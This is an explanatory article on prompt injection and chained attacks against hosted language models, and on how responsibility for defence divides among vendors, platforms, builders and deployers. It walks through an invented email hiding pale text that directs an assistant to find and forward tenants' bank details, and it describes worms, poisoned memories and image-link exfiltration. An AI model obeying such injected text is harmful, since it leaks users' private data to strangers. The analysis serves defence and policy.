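# Prompt injection and chained prompt attacks on hosted language models: who is responsible for defending against them

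## Prompt injection, chained attacks and the parties involved

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that responds to text with text. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model acts on them against the interests of the people it is meant to serve. A successful attack can leak private files, send messages in somebody else's name or run code on a victim's computer. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software weaknesses, has placed prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023.

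Most organisations that use a language model use a hosted one, which runs on the servers of its vendor or a cloud company. Customers reach it over a network and can neither inspect nor retrain it. One company trains the model, another often builds a product on it, and a third connects that product to its own mail and files. Each controls some of the defences, but none can see or change the whole system, and they disagree about who should be responsible for defending it.

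### How an application assembles a prompt

In an invented example, a property-management firm subscribes to an email assistant that can search staff mailboxes, summarise messages and send replies. A small software company, the application builder, wrote the assistant and rents the model through a cloud company's hosting platform. The assistant reads and sends mail through a connector from another supplier. A lettings manager at the firm asks the assistant to summarise the unread mail.

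The request that reaches the model contains more than the manager's sentence. The harness, which is the software around the model, starts with the system prompt, the builder's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, how it should write and what it must not do. It then adds descriptions of the tools the model may call, here a search function and a send function. After these it adds the manager's request, anything the product has stored from earlier sessions, and any documents a search has returned. Damianakis and Psounis write the whole as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the set of data segments. The model should follow s and u, and treat everything in d as material to work on.

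The vendor may add its own text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools*, the company's service builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the customer wrote. The template in Anthropic's *Implement tool use* starts with a sentence introducing the tools, followed by formatting rules, tool definitions and then the customer's own instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, allows OpenAI to insert system messages whose contents, and even existence, a builder may not know about.

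Tools turn this into a loop. OpenAI's *harmony response format* documents the prompt layout for the company's downloadable open-weight models, a layout that mimics the one behind its hosted service. In its worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model outputs a request to call a weather function. The harness runs the function, appends the result as a new message, and sends everything from the first instruction to the temperature back to the model for its next output. In the email assistant, the appended result contains the body of a stranger's message instead of a temperature. A model connected to tools so that its output causes actions is called an agent.

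### Why nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data

Software splits the assembled text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives them as one sequence. Reserved tokens mark where each message starts and which role it belongs to. OpenAI's format has five roles, ranked from highest to lowest authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In its hosted service, OpenAI reserves "system" messages for itself, so what builders usually call the system prompt goes in as a "developer" message. If a tool result conflicts with the builder's instructions, the model should follow the builder's instructions.

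That ranking is a tendency the vendor trains into the model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A programmer can send a database a command and a value separately, and the database will then never run the value as a command, even if an attacker wrote it. A language model, however, uses every token it receives in the same way, to predict the next one.

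Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the observation into a theorem. A model's first step is to look up each token in a table and replace it with a list of numbers, its embedding. The table holds one entry per token, so the word "send" gets the same numbers in the builder's instructions as in a stranger's email. Suppose an observer sees some internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, both being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

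P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible guesser still errs once in a hundred tries, and only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The proof holds for the first step, the raw embeddings, because instructions and emails share a vocabulary. But the model's decisions depend on later layers, which mix in position, context and role markers. Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove that instructions and emails also overlap in those layers. The theorem also does not establish the size of the error, so it rules out a guarantee, but a model could still fail very rarely. It does not apply to systems where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

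In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured whether a model identifies the role of a passage, such as user text or its own reasoning, by the passage's markers or by its style. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, on identical web text wrapped in each role's markers in turn. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Style outweighed the markers in this test. Passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with 85 per cent probability under the correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was marked as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send private data to an attacker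 (exfiltration), the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probe found the least role confusion to 70 per cent where it found the most.

One conversation in one small model would be weak evidence on its own, but the exfiltration result links the internal measurement to behaviour. The result also explains why the vendor-controlled markers work poorly as a defence, since attackers can still control how their text sounds. However, only the vendor could repeat the experiment on a hosted model, because the probe needs internal states that customers never receive.

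A vendor could try to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token, so that the same word is represented by different numbers depending on whether it is an instruction or data. Models trained this way separated instructions from data better and did better on prompt injection tests, with no loss of performance. Only a party that trains the model can make this change, and somebody still has to tell the system which tokens are data.

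### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation made the model output something else instead. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and poorly written software runs them. Both flaws arose because programmers joined their own instructions to untrusted text and passed on the result. Willison hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had such an interface and was still open to attack through the data input. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible,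 on current architectures.

Those first attacks were direct prompt injections, in which the attacker was the person typing into the application. In the notation above, the hostile text sits in u. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user and the hostile text sits in d. The attacker plants the text in untrusted content, meaning material from someone with no authority to instruct the model, for the application to retrieve, and the user becomes the victim. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in a CV, and the model treats it as an instruction to approve the application.

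Unlike direct injection, indirect injection also scales, because one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant opens it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or roughly one in every 100,000. That rate suggests little risk for casual browsing, but it is a poor guide to the risk from email, where an attacker can choose the recipient.

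A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its vendor's rules, for example by producing instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection instead overrides the instructions of an application or its user, which may have nothing to do with safety. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of a support bot pushed into recommending a competitor. This breaks only the application's own rule, since no vendor trained the model to refuse such a request. By their definition, an attack cannot be an injection if the model has no system prompt and no user it could be turned against.

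These terms are often used more loosely. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and the boundary blurs in practice. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as successive steps, in which injection gets the hostile text in front of the model and jailbreaking overcomes a refusal if there is one. Often there is no refusal because the injected request looks like routine work. An email assistant, for example, regularly forwards mail, so it has no reason to refuse a request to forward more. The distinction matters for responsibility because the vendor wrote the rules that a jailbreak breaks and can train the model against such breaches. The rules that an injection breaks may exist only in one builder's system prompt or one user's mind.

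### Chained attacks

Prompt chaining, which means feeding one model output into the next prompt, is ordinary engineering. A product might use one call to extract the dates from a lease, a second to draft a letter from them and a third to check the letter. Similarly, when a coding agent's session grows too long, the harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. But chaining can also carry an outsider's words from one call into the next as the model's own output, with no trace of who wrote them.

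A chained prompt attack reaches its goal through several linked steps, using hand-offs of this kind or creating its own. Brodt and colleagues compare such attacks to malware and divide them into seven stages, from first access through persistence and spread to the final theft or damage. They found that at least 21 of 36 incidents and studies between February 2023 and January 2026 passed through four or more stages, while no case from 2023 involved persistence or spread. They chose prominent cases and included researchers' demonstrations, so the count is much better evidence of what has become possible than of what criminals do. Damianakis and Psounis see less novelty in these attacks, and describe poisoned memories and messages between agents as new channels for familiar tricks. They may well be right about the wording of attacks, but the channel still matters because it determines whose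 component the text passed through, and so who had a chance to stop it.

The simplest chained attack takes place in a single conversation. The attacker spreads a request over several turns that each look harmless, so a filter that examines one message at a time flags little. Pant and colleagues cite success rates of 90 to 99 per cent for such attacks on open-weight models, without giving the number of attempts allowed. Those attacks split up harmful requests, which makes them closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injection, and a downloaded model lacks any filters a hosting platform might add.

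An attack placed in stored memory can take effect later. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two versions. In one, the hostile text sits in a mailbox, calendar or document store and takes effect only if a search retrieves it. In the other, it enters the product's long-term memory, which the harness adds to every later conversation whether or not it is relevant. An injected instruction can also be conditional, taking effect only when the user does some everyday thing. By then the original email may be gone, and the harm appears in a session that contained no outside content.

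Other chains pass through tools and agents. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and return text straight into the model's prompt. For systems with several agents, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave tells an orchestrating model to treat its subagents' outputs as information and never as commands. But the orchestrator acts as operator or user to its subagents, and its messages carry that authority. If hostile text has already compromised the orchestrator, the subagents receive it as a legitimate order.

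Some injected text reproduces itself. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an email program that can read and send messages could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, and Brodt and colleagues date the first demonstration of such a worm to March 2024. Documents can also spread injections. In *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, Willison records a July 2026 demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot for Word, which copied hidden instructions from a source document into the new one it was drafting. The new document could then infect the next, even after the attacker's original was gone.

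### Who can see and change what

Six parties stand between the attacker and the harm. The Frontier Model Forum uses a slightly different list, which groups everyone who serves an agent to users under "deployers" and has no separate entry for the hosting platform. Keeping these parties separate is useful for hosted models because often one company writes the harness, another runs the servers and a third has its mail at risk.

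| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor: trains the model and decides when to update it | The model's internal states and training data; live traffic only if it runs the platform or receives data from it | The model itself, the ranking of instructions it learns, the release and retirement of versions |
| Hosting platform: the service through which customers call the model | Requests and responses from many customers, within the limits of its contracts | Prompt formatting, filters before and after the model, logging, access to accounts |
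| Application builder: builds the product | Its own system prompt, the tool calls and the model's replies; perhaps not the vendor's added messages or the model's full reasoning | The system prompt, the harness, the choice of tools, checks on each action |
| Deploying organisation: puts the product to use | Its own accounts, permissions and mail logs; rarely the assembled prompt | Which data and staff the product can reach, rules on outgoing mail, whether to use the product at all |
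| Tool supplier: provides connectors and other tools | Calls to its own tool and the data the tool returns | The tool's code, its description and the form in which it returns content |
| User: makes the request | The conversation on screen and sometimes the tool activity | The request, the permissions granted, approval of an action when the product asks for it |

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI is vendor, platform and builder for ChatGPT, and a firm that writes its own assistant is both builder and deploying organisation. Where the roles are split, a party may not understand what it can see. For example, the platform can read an instruction to send a file to a certain address without knowing whether the address belongs to a thief or to the customer's accountant. The *Model Spec* says that a model reached through OpenAI's programming interface cannot tell whether there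 is an end user separate from the developer.

With central hosting, an update by the vendor or platform reaches every customer without anyone having to install it. When a researcher showed in 2026 that Claude's web-reading tool could leak personal details by following a trail of links, Anthropic fixed the problem by removing the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched, as Willison records. That fix changed ordinary software around the model, but changes to the model itself come more slowly. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance from March 2026, warns that language models do not get the overnight patches people expect of other software. The guidance adds that tests and safeguards rarely carry over fully from one model version to the next, so an update that helps most customers can undo the careful prompt wording of a few.

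Hosting also gathers evidence of attacks in one place. If an attacker sends the same hostile message to a thousand firms, each firm sees one odd email, while a platform that serves them all could see a pattern. How much the platform can examine depends on its contracts and how long it keeps data. A vendor whose model runs on another company's cloud may see none of these messages.

Customers of a hosted model can change what goes into it and what happens to its output, but not the model itself. Builders who use an open-weight model can retrain it, probe its internal states or change how it encodes untrusted text, though they must maintain it themselves. If a hosted model has a weakness, every product built on it shares that weakness until the vendor acts.

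### A hostile email, step by step

One of the unread messages at the property-management firm comes from outside and looks like a contractor's quotation. Below the prices, in type too pale for a person to notice, the sender has written a request for any AI assistant that processes the mail to find recent messages containing tenants' bank details and send copies to an outside address. The sender has no account with the firm, the builder, the platform or the vendor, and controls only the body of that email.

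The mail connector fetches the message and returns all of it, including the pale text. The connector's supplier could strip out text invisible to human readers or label the message as external, but it cannot know what the assistant will do next. The harness pastes the result into the prompt below the builder's instructions and the manager's request. The builder has already made the most important decision, which was to let the same session read strangers' mail, search private mail and send messages. The builder could have withheld the send function while outside mail was in the prompt.

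The platform turns the prompt into tokens and may run a classifier over them to look for injections. A classifier is a probabilistic control, meaning that it depends on a model's output and so sometimes fails. If it misses the passage, the only remaining defence is the vendor's training of the model. In most runs the model may summarise the quotation, perhaps adding that it contains a strange request. In an unlucky run it outputs a call to the search function, receives the tenants' messages, and outputs a call to send them on. The assistant has then used the manager's authority on a stranger's behalf, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. This is not a jailbreak, because the vendor has no rule against forwarding mail.

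At this point the mail is still inside the firm. A language model can only output a request to send it, which the harness must carry out. The builder can therefore add a deterministic control to the harness, meaning a rule in ordinary software that applies regardless of what the model outputs. The harness could refuse to send to any outside address the manager has not written to before, or it could ask the manager for approval. If it asks, the manager sees a box with an unfamiliar address in the middle of a busy morning, without having seen the pale text that would explain it. Finally, the firm could set its mail server to hold bulk forwarding to outside addresses, and it could have given the assistant access to one shared folder instead of every mailbox.

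If all of this fails and the mail goes out, the firm's server log records an ordinary message from the manager's account. The builder's log, if the builder keeps one, records a search followed by a send. The platform may hold the full prompt for a while, or may have deleted it under its contract. The vendor, whose model produced the harmful output, may never learn of the attack unless one of the others reports it.

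## The view that the application builder is responsible

The software company in the email example chose what its assistant could read and do. Some hold that whoever makes such choices must also defend the product. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, takes this position for Bedrock, its platform for hosting models from several vendors.

*Prompt injection security*, a page in AWS's Bedrock documentation, applies the "shared responsibility model" that AWS uses for all its cloud services. AWS secures the data centres, the network and the Bedrock service itself, while customers secure the applications and data they put there. AWS writes that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". The page had this wording in June 2026, and AWS uses the same text for its European Sovereign Cloud. AWS justifies the split by comparing Bedrock with its database services.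 It supplies a secure database engine, but customers write the code that queries it and must protect that code against SQL injection.

### What AWS asks its customers to do

AWS recommends these measures:

- Validate and sanitise all user input, which includes removing or escaping special characters and checking that the input has the expected format.
- Write secure code, with parameterised queries, no joining of input strings, and least privilege (giving each component only the access it needs).
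- Test the application regularly, through simulated attacks and automated analysis of the code.
- Keep Bedrock's software libraries up to date and follow AWS's security bulletins.
- Consider Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that the platform offers.
- For agents, attach a guardrail, switch on a preliminary step in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe, and state in the system prompt what the agent can and cannot do.

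Much of this advice comes from web security and suits language models badly, though testing and least privilege do carry over. Escaping works in a database language because a few characters have special meanings there, but an attack in plain English needs none of them. A harness also can't avoid joining strings, because that is how it makes a prompt. The checks on user input miss an indirect injection like the one in the email example, because it does not come from the user.

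AWS has accepted the builder's role for its own products. In its security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the company responded to blog posts describing prompt injection in its coding assistants. If a user had an assistant open a malicious file, the assistant could run certain commands without asking for confirmation. On this view, whoever builds the product is responsible for defending it, including a company that also trains or hosts models.

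### What only the builder knows

A vendor sells the same model to banks, schools and game studios, and whether a sentence is an attack depends on the product that receives it. An email asking for invoices to go to a new address is dangerous to an assistant that can send mail, but ordinary input for a product that sorts phishing reports. Some products need the model to follow instructions in text it retrieves, as when a programmer tells a coding agent to follow a project's setup guide. Those products would stop working if the vendor trained the model to ignore every instruction in a document, whereas the builder of an email summariser could adopt that rule without losing anything.

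The builder also knows which actions would do damage. It wrote or chose the tools, so it can tell a harmless search from a payment and require approval only for the payment. A general-purpose vendor sees the name and arguments of a requested function call, but has little idea what happens when the function runs.

Joseph Thacker, who hunts for security flaws in AI products, treats prompt injection as the way an attacker delivers an attack, and looks for the flaw in what the application then allows (*Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, 2025). He complains that companies that receive several reports labelled "prompt injection" sometimes treat them as duplicates, although they describe different bugs with different fixes.

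One such bug is a chat window that displays images from any web address. Injected text can make the model output a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private data written into the address. The user's browser then sends the data to that server when it requests the image. The builder can prevent this by loading images only from approved addresses. This requires no change to the model and works even when the injection succeeds.

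The argument is weaker where a builder leaves these choices to others. In the example, the property-management firm, not the software company, decided that the assistant could read every mailbox, and users of a general assistant may connect tools its builder has never seen. AWS's division of responsibility covers only AWS and "the customer", which here is the software company. It leaves out the property-management firm, whose tenants' bank details are at risk.

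### SQL injection and its fix

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the firm's website has a box for finding a tenant by surname. A careless program builds its command by joining three pieces of text: the opening `SELECT * FROM tenants WHERE surname = '`, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. The quotation marks show where the surname starts and ends. A visitor who types O'Brien breaks the program by accident, because the apostrophe ends the surname early and the database tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker can deliberately type a quotation mark followed by SQL, and the database may run that SQL with all the access the website has.

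With a parameterised query, the program instead sends `SELECT * FROM tenants WHERE surname = ?`. The database works out what this command does, treating the question mark as a placeholder. The program supplies the surname separately, and the database compares it with the stored surnames. The structure of the command is already fixed, so the visitor's input can't change it, whether that input is O'Brien or SQL code.

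This protects every value the program passes in this way. It requires a small change to the code, and a reviewer can check for it by reading the program. AWS's division of labour is reasonable for databases because the supplier provides a working mechanism and the customer only has to use it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Language models have no equivalent of that question mark. In the December 2025 article that contrasted models with databases, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre calls the comparison dangerous because people experienced in web security tend to assume that prompt injection has a similar solution. David C argues that detecting attacks, labelling untrusted text as data and training models to favour instructions can all help, but that none of them supplies the boundary models lack. Filters for known hostile phrases are especially weak because an attacker can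 keep rewording a request. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

AWS's analogy fails because a builder could follow every item on AWS's list and still sell a product that a stranger can sometimes take over by sending an email. How often that happens depends partly on the model, which the builder cannot change. It makes little sense to hold builders to a standard of prevention that they cannot meet with any available tool.

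Even if the objection is right, the builder still controls what the model can access. David C measures the possible impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and the builder chooses those tools. If the email assistant could only write summaries, the pale text in the contractor's quotation could at worst produce a misleading summary. David C also advises builders to log tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them. Most of this advice is for the people who design and run the system. Under this account, the builder's duty is to limit what a successful injection can do.

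The history of SQL injection also supports AWS's position less than the comparison implies. According to David C, the attack dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults and better approaches. Website builders controlled their own code throughout those years, but defaults come largely from the suppliers of programming tools. Builders therefore needed suppliers' help even in the example used to argue for builder responsibility.

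### Which flaws vendors pay researchers to find

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers who report security flaws. The rules on scope are only a rough guide to what the company considers its own job to fix, because it may also exclude reports that it finds too numerous or too hard to reproduce.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, including makers of applications as well as models. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them, while three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Policies were more likely to accept flaws described by the harm than by the technique. Nine accepted reports of improper access to data, eight accepted failures of authorisation, and none excluded either. Vendors that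 excluded AI flaws gave reasons including a lack of demonstrable impact, behaviour they considered normal for a model, and results that researchers could not reproduce consistently.

Google makes the same distinction. Its AI reward programme, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks as "content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, so a researcher who shows only that the model followed an attacker's instructions earns nothing. But the programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

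Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers rewards of $250 to $30,000 but excludes injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft refers researchers who find flaws in the underlying OpenAI model to OpenAI. At a 2025 hacking event, Microsoft doubled the reward for injections that stole a user's data without any action by the user. In February and March 2026, it ran a bounty programme for the workplace version of Copilot that excluded flaws in any "user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". This exclusion reflects the builder view because it makes customers responsible for unsafe agents they create with Microsoft's tools.

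GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lists prompt injection as an ineligible submission for Copilot, even when the injection is hidden in files or comments. It wants reports showing that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository, or that its changes skipped a required review. AWS did not mention prompt injection in its July 2025 disclosure policy, and ruled out testing its customers' assets. A researcher who finds an injection in a customer's Bedrock application would have to report it to the builder.

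OpenAI moved towards accepting such reports in March 2026, when it announced a bounty for safety problems that includes attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain outside the programme. An attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which makes reports easier to check but excludes a serious class of attack. An injection that succeeds once in ten tries would not qualify, but an attacker who sent it to 100 users could expect about ten victims.

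Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 cover its infrastructure and code but exclude problems with "model content and responses", and they do not mention prompt injection by name. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes an earlier case that raised some uncertainty about it, in which the researcher Johann Rehberger used an injection to make Claude upload a user's data to Rehberger's own Anthropic account. Anthropic now treats such flaws as reportable. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate programme to find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably defeat the company's safeguards whatever the request.

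These rules fit Thacker's argument better than AWS's. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay researchers for reporting some injections in the companies' own products, provided the researcher can show harm to someone else. They mostly don't treat a model's tendency to follow injected text as a flaw in itself.

### Reports that vendors turned away

Researchers complain that vendors apply these limits too broadly. In *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an April 2026 opinion piece in Security Boulevard, a security company's representative describes reporting flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. Vendors "almost universally" replied that the problems were out of scope, saying they were responsible only for the model itself. The article names neither the vendors nor the flaws, so readers cannot judge how many of the refusals were justified.

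One dispute concerns Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop application to other programs. The security company LayerX showed that if a user asked Claude to check recent events and "take care of it", instructions in a calendar event could lead Claude to run code on the user's computer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic declined to fix the problem in February 2026, saying it fell outside the company's threat model. It said users had chosen to install the tools and had allowed them to run without asking for permission.

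Anthropic has a point, since the attack depended on a user who had switched off the approval step. LayerX, which sells browser security, also assigned the flaw its maximum severity score itself. But Anthropic built the desktop application and distributes the extensions, which run with full access to the computer. The builder view would seem to make Anthropic responsible, but Anthropic passed the duty to the user. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic similarly makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them.

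Microsoft's refusals to classify reports as vulnerabilities can follow directly from its written rules. In January 2026 it told the engineer John Russell that four reports about Copilot did not qualify, according to *Copilot and Prompt Injection*, a blog post by the security firm TecnetOne. One report concerned injections that revealed the system prompt, and Microsoft's bounty rules list such findings among those that typically earn no award.

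The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* recounts how the researcher Aonan Guan used injected text to steal access keys from coding agents made by three other vendors, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub first called its case a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three published an advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that security scanners use to find known flaws. Customers running an older version therefore had no reliable way to learn that they were exposed.

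That silence is hard to reconcile with making builders responsible, because a builder cannot respond to a weakness it has not heard about. AWS's disclosure policy is better on this point because it provides for CVEs when customers have to act.

Information also fails to travel in the other direction. Piao and colleagues found no disclosure channel at 36 per cent of the vendors they studied, compared with 8 per cent of model providers. Model providers were also much more likely than other vendors to have a policy that addressed AI flaws. Some builders fix injection flaws without such a policy. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched one that let injected text run arbitrary code. But a researcher who finds a weakness in an application may not know which model it uses or whether the flaw is in the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that builders either forward such reports to the model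 provider or disclose which AI services they rely on, so that researchers know where to report flaws.

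## The view that the model vendor is responsible

The vendor may be the only company that can fix the cause of a prompt injection attack. The tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email comes from the model itself, and customers who rent a hosted model cannot retrain it. On this view, the vendor has the main duty to defend against these attacks, and should train its models to resist injected instructions and tell customers how often the models still follow them.

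### Control, reach and knowledge

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, with different companies controlling different layers. It proposes that whoever controls a layer should be liable when that layer fails. Under this proposal, naming a downstream company as the owner of the finished system does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. AWS's statement that prevention "lies with the customer" would therefore not settle who is responsible for the model.

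A vendor's improvements also protect more products than a builder's filter, which covers only one. A more resistant model protects every product that moves to the new version, including those whose builders have never heard of prompt injection.

Vendors also know more about how their models fail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the companies deploying a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. A small company can send test attacks to a hosted model, but it sees only the replies, and the next model update may make its results out of date. OpenAI, by comparison, trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

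### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic case for this view draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) summarises it as holding that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the least cost. Where several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in doing so.

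Suppose one vendor sells a model to 1,000 builders, and injections cause £10,000 of harm a year in each builder's product, or £10 million in all. The vendor could spend £2 million a year training the model to resist injections better, which would halve the harm in every product and save £5 million. A builder could halve the harm in its own product with a filter, but the filter would cost £6,000 a year to run and save only £5,000. On these figures, the vendor should do the work as long as it has more than 400 builders.

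The vendor may still not invest in making its models safer. If contracts leave every loss with the builders, the vendor gains from safer models only by charging more for them. The improvement costs the vendor £2 million and is worth £5 million a year to its customers, so the vendor must capture 40 per cent of that value in higher fees to break even. If it can capture only 30 per cent, it will not invest, even though the vendor and builders together would have been £3 million better off.

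Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives this shortfall in a formal model. A provider chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains over fees with *m* competing firms, which can add training of their own. The provider's return grows with the number of firms, but it keeps only a share φ of what each one gains. With subscription fees, and as long as the firms still do some training themselves, the provider's level of training is proportional to

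(φm)^(1/(1 − ρ))

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well its training carries over to the firms' own tasks. The level that would maximise the whole industry's profit is the same expression with φ set to 1. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry.

Tsoy's model concerns accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. Attackers adapt, so the model is a poor guide to how much training would be enough to stop them. The shortfall in training should still occur with attacks, because it depends only on who benefits from the training.

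My invented figures favour placing the duty on the vendor partly because the builders' filter prevented so little harm for its price. Suppose instead that each builder can spend £1,000 a year to make its harness hold any message to an unfamiliar address until the user approves it, and that this prevents 80 per cent of the harm. The table adds the cost of prevention to the harm that remains.

| Who acts | Yearly cost with 1,000 builders | Yearly cost with 3,000 builders |
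|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £10 million | £30 million |
| Vendor only | £7 million | £17 million |
| Builders only | £3 million | £9 million |
| Vendor and builders | £4 million | £8 million |

With 1,000 builders, the vendor should now do nothing, because training would cost it £2 million and prevent only half of the £2 million of harm that remains after the approval step. With 3,000 builders, both the vendor and the builders should act. If the vendor could not recover the cost of training through its fees, a rule that made builders bear every loss would cost £1 million a year more than the best outcome. A rule that made the vendor reimburse every loss would cost £9 million more, because no builder would have a reason to pay for the approval step.

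Other assumptions matter as much. If busy users approve almost everything, so that the approval step prevents only 5 per cent of the harm, the step costs more than it saves and training is again the better choice. If one payments product accounts for most of the losses, restricting that product is far cheaper than retraining the model. The benefit of training may also shrink as attackers adapt. If training cuts the chance that a hostile email succeeds from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, an attacker who sends two emails instead of one has almost the same chance as before.

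### What vendors publish about resistance to injection

A builder that accepts full responsibility for its product still needs to know how often the model will fail. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars, that sellers earn too little from improving quality if buyers cannot observe it. Publishing test results could therefore be the vendor's duty regardless of who pays for the damage.

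Builders need test results for the kind of product they are making. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety document published with the model, gave attack success rates for four types of use, over 1 to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. Where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, more than half of the attacks succeeded within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. An average of these two results would have misled builders of both kinds of product.

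Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 covered prompt injection in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and included tests with an attacker that adapted to the model's responses. Anthropic acknowledged in it that the coding results were worse than the previous model's. VentureBeat compared vendors that spring and found that the others had published much less. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks through connectors. The score was lower than the previous model's, but OpenAI did not present this as a regression. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to injection without giving a figure. Google was nevertheless testing for injection, and had described its methods in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

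Both companies have since published more. In August 2026 OpenAI reported separate success rates for direct and indirect injection against its GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, added results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks across coding, computer use and tool use, and estimated how often they would succeed within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to compare new models with earlier ones.

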